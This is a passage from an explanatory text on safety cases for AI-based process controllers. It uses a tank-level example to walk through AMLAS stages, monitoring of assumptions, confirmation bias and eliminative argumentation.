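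A rule for returning to conventional control has the same gap. If the switch happens once the reading is 10 cm from the setpoint, the slow drift in the earlier example never triggers it.

A complete record of the training data is not enough to determine how a finished network will behave. Ladkin (2022), in *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review*, cites work by a Cambridge group showing that the same data can produce networks that behave differently if presented in a different order. The safety evidence therefore has to come from the particular network that the plant will run.

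A signed approval also doesn't show whether the plant has changed since it was signed. Suppose the company raises production, so that the inflow to the tank increases from 10 to 15 cm a minute. The controller then has to open the valve further to hold the level, and the largest sensor error the tank can tolerate without overflowing falls from 50 cm to 25 cm.

The higher inflow also makes the float switch less effective. The switch trips with at least 8 cm left below the rim, which gave the inlet valve 48 seconds to close at the old inflow but gives it only 32 at the new one. A valve that takes 40 seconds was fast enough when the engineer approved it, but may now be too slow. One change has weakened the protection from both the AI controller and its independent backup, while all the paperwork remains in order.

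Smaller changes can matter too. TR 5469 gives the example of a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage, which shifts the data a model receives. Maintenance staff might consider this a like-for-like replacement and see no reason to tell whoever is responsible for the AI.

### What written requirements achieve

The documents are still useful despite these limits, because many accidents have causes that analysing a controller would not reveal. At Buncefield, for example, the independent switch failed because staff had not fitted a padlock. A written test procedure with a named person responsible for it might have led someone to notice that the padlock was missing.

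The December 2025 guidance recommends that companies define who is responsible for the data, the model and its daily use, so that nobody can assume after an incident that it was someone else's job. Standards and guidance also make engineers analyze hazards before they see how well the AI performs. For example, engineers cannot answer TR 5469's first question about test data without a list of hazards.

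In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI*, Kindermann (2025) draws on his experience as head of functional safety at the sensor manufacturer Pepperl+Fuchs. He describes people who feed data into a system "and cheer if it showed nice behaviour". He thinks it is worth asking such developers how they manage requirements and versions and how they prove that their concept is valid, even for functions that need less reliability than SIL 1. He also expects that engineers may one day have to justify not using AI if it would have prevented an accident. A standard that only forbids AI would not help them decide whether to use it.

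The last benefit is that an outsider can audit the evidence, though this is harder with AI than with ordinary software. Belliardi warns that incidents involving machine learning may not be reproducible, that auditing may sometimes be impossible, and that engineers often cannot repair one faulty part without retraining the model. A plant can reduce these problems by recording the inputs, commands and model version at every step. For a fixed network like the tank's controller, an auditor could then reproduce any of its commands exactly.

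### From requirement to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It explains why test results are good enough to meet a requirement such as "test for robustness". The argument breaks one main claim into smaller ones until each rests on a proof, a test or a record that a reviewer can check. TR 5469 also suggests presenting the overall argument for accepting an AI system in this form, which it calls an assurance case.

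The best-known method for machine learning is AMLAS, which Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues at the University of York published in 2021. It has six stages, each of which produces evidence and part of the argument. The table applies them to a virtual sensor that estimates the level in the tank.

| AMLAS stage | What engineers have to justify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What the plant's safety requires of the model | The estimate may never be more than 0.3 m too low |
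| Requirements | How this translates into measurable performance and robustness | The limit holds for all liquids in use and for stated errors in each input |
| Data | That the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced | Records include startups, and not only steady operation |
| Training | The choice of model and how it learned | A small network passes tests on data kept out of training |
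| Verification | That the finished model meets its requirements | A separate team uses data that the developers have never seen, or a verifier |
| Deployment | That the model still meets them in the real system | Engineers test it on the plant's PLC and log its errors in operation |

If the model fails at one stage, the engineers go back to an earlier one. For instance, if verification shows large errors during startups, they may need to collect more data or narrow the claim to exclude startups.

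AMLAS makes it harder to hide a gap between requirement and test, because a reviewer can see that the 0.3 m limit comes from the tank and check whether the test used the same limit. But engineers still choose the numbers, and a well-organized argument can contain a wrong number. AMLAS also deals mainly with models that learn from examples with known answers. An AI controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't have such examples, so engineers have to adapt the data and training stages.

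### A short safety case for the tank

For the one-neuron controller, the main claim could be that the true level never exceeds 1.5 m while the controller is in charge. The argument allows for a sensor that reads up to 0.3 m low and an inflow of up to 12 cm a minute, 20% above normal.

If the level is 1.5 m and the sensor reads 1.2 m, the controller opens the valve to 1.4. The level then falls, because 14 cm a minute flows out and at most 12 cm flows in. Lower levels and smaller errors never lead to a next level above 1.5 m. The levels up to 1.5 m therefore form an invariant set under these assumptions. This short proof is only a small part of the safety case, because each assumption needs evidence and a way to find out when it no longer holds.

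| Assumption | Evidence | Monitoring that withdraws the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor reads at most 0.3 m low | Calibration records and tests with each liquid in use | A second level instrument of a different type differs by more than 0.2 m |
| The inflow is at most 12 cm a minute | Pump data and flow records | The flow meter shows more than 11 cm a minute |
| The outlet valve obeys its commands | Tests of the valve over its full range | The measured valve position is more than 0.1 below the command |
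| The PLC runs the version that the proof covers | A comparison of the installed file with the verified one | The file changes, or anyone retrains the controller |
| The tank matches the process model | A comparison of predicted and measured levels | Staff change the tank, pipes or liquid |

The alarm limits are tighter than the assumptions so that the monitoring can act before the claim fails. If the second level instrument is accurate to 2 cm, a difference of 0.2 m between the two readings means that the main sensor is wrong by at most 0.22 m, leaving a margin of 8 cm. With the drift of 1 mm a minute from the earlier example, the warning comes after about 3 hours and 20 minutes, when the true level is about 1.2 m.

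Operators also need to know what to do when the claim no longer holds. If the two level instruments disagree, the plant should close the inlet until someone finds out which is wrong. If the pump is changed, the argument should be redone with the new inflow. With this monitoring, the claim in the example of increased production would have been withdrawn as soon as the flow meter reading passed 11 cm a minute, even if no one had updated the documents.

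The argument so far does not include a failure rate. The engineers may also claim that an assumption fails unnoticed at most once in ten years. To support that figure with 95% confidence from operating experience alone, they would need 30 years of relevant records without such a failure. Few plants have such records, so a reviewer should ask where the figure comes from.

### Confirmation bias and proposed remedies

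In 2011, Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warned that safety cases can suffer from confirmation bias. People who set out to show that a system is safe may look for evidence that supports this conclusion and overlook evidence against it. For example, an engineer who wants to show that a tank is safe can easily collect a year of data from normal operation, but if the sensor never stuck during that year, the data won't show what happens when it does.

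The standard example of a flawed safety case is the one for the British Nimrod surveillance aircraft. A Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work largely as paperwork. People could make the same assumption about an AI controller that has run for four years without incident.

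Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases", to direct attention to what could go wrong, and make them shorter and easier to understand. He also wanted the people who operate a system to help write its case. Leveson proposes that analysts instead try to show that the system is unsafe and report what they find.

In eliminative argumentation, a method that Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University, engineers list specific reasons why each claim in a safety case might be false. Their confidence in a claim increases only as they rule these reasons out. Bloomfield and Rushby take a similar approach in Assurance 2.0, in which reviewers record such doubts, called defeaters, together with the answers, so that unresolved doubts remain visible in the final version.

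One doubt in the tank's safety case is that both level instruments could be wrong at the same time. The two are of different types, so a lighter liquid should not cause the same error in both. But if both send their readings through one network device, an intruder who controlled that device could falsify both readings so that they match. The safety case should list this doubt as open until the second instrument has its own cable and hardware.

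The list of doubts depends on what its writers know. A control engineer may think of drift and noise but not of foam on the surface, which the operators see every week. An independent reviewer helps most if the company lets them reject the safety case and gives them access to the plant as well as the documents.
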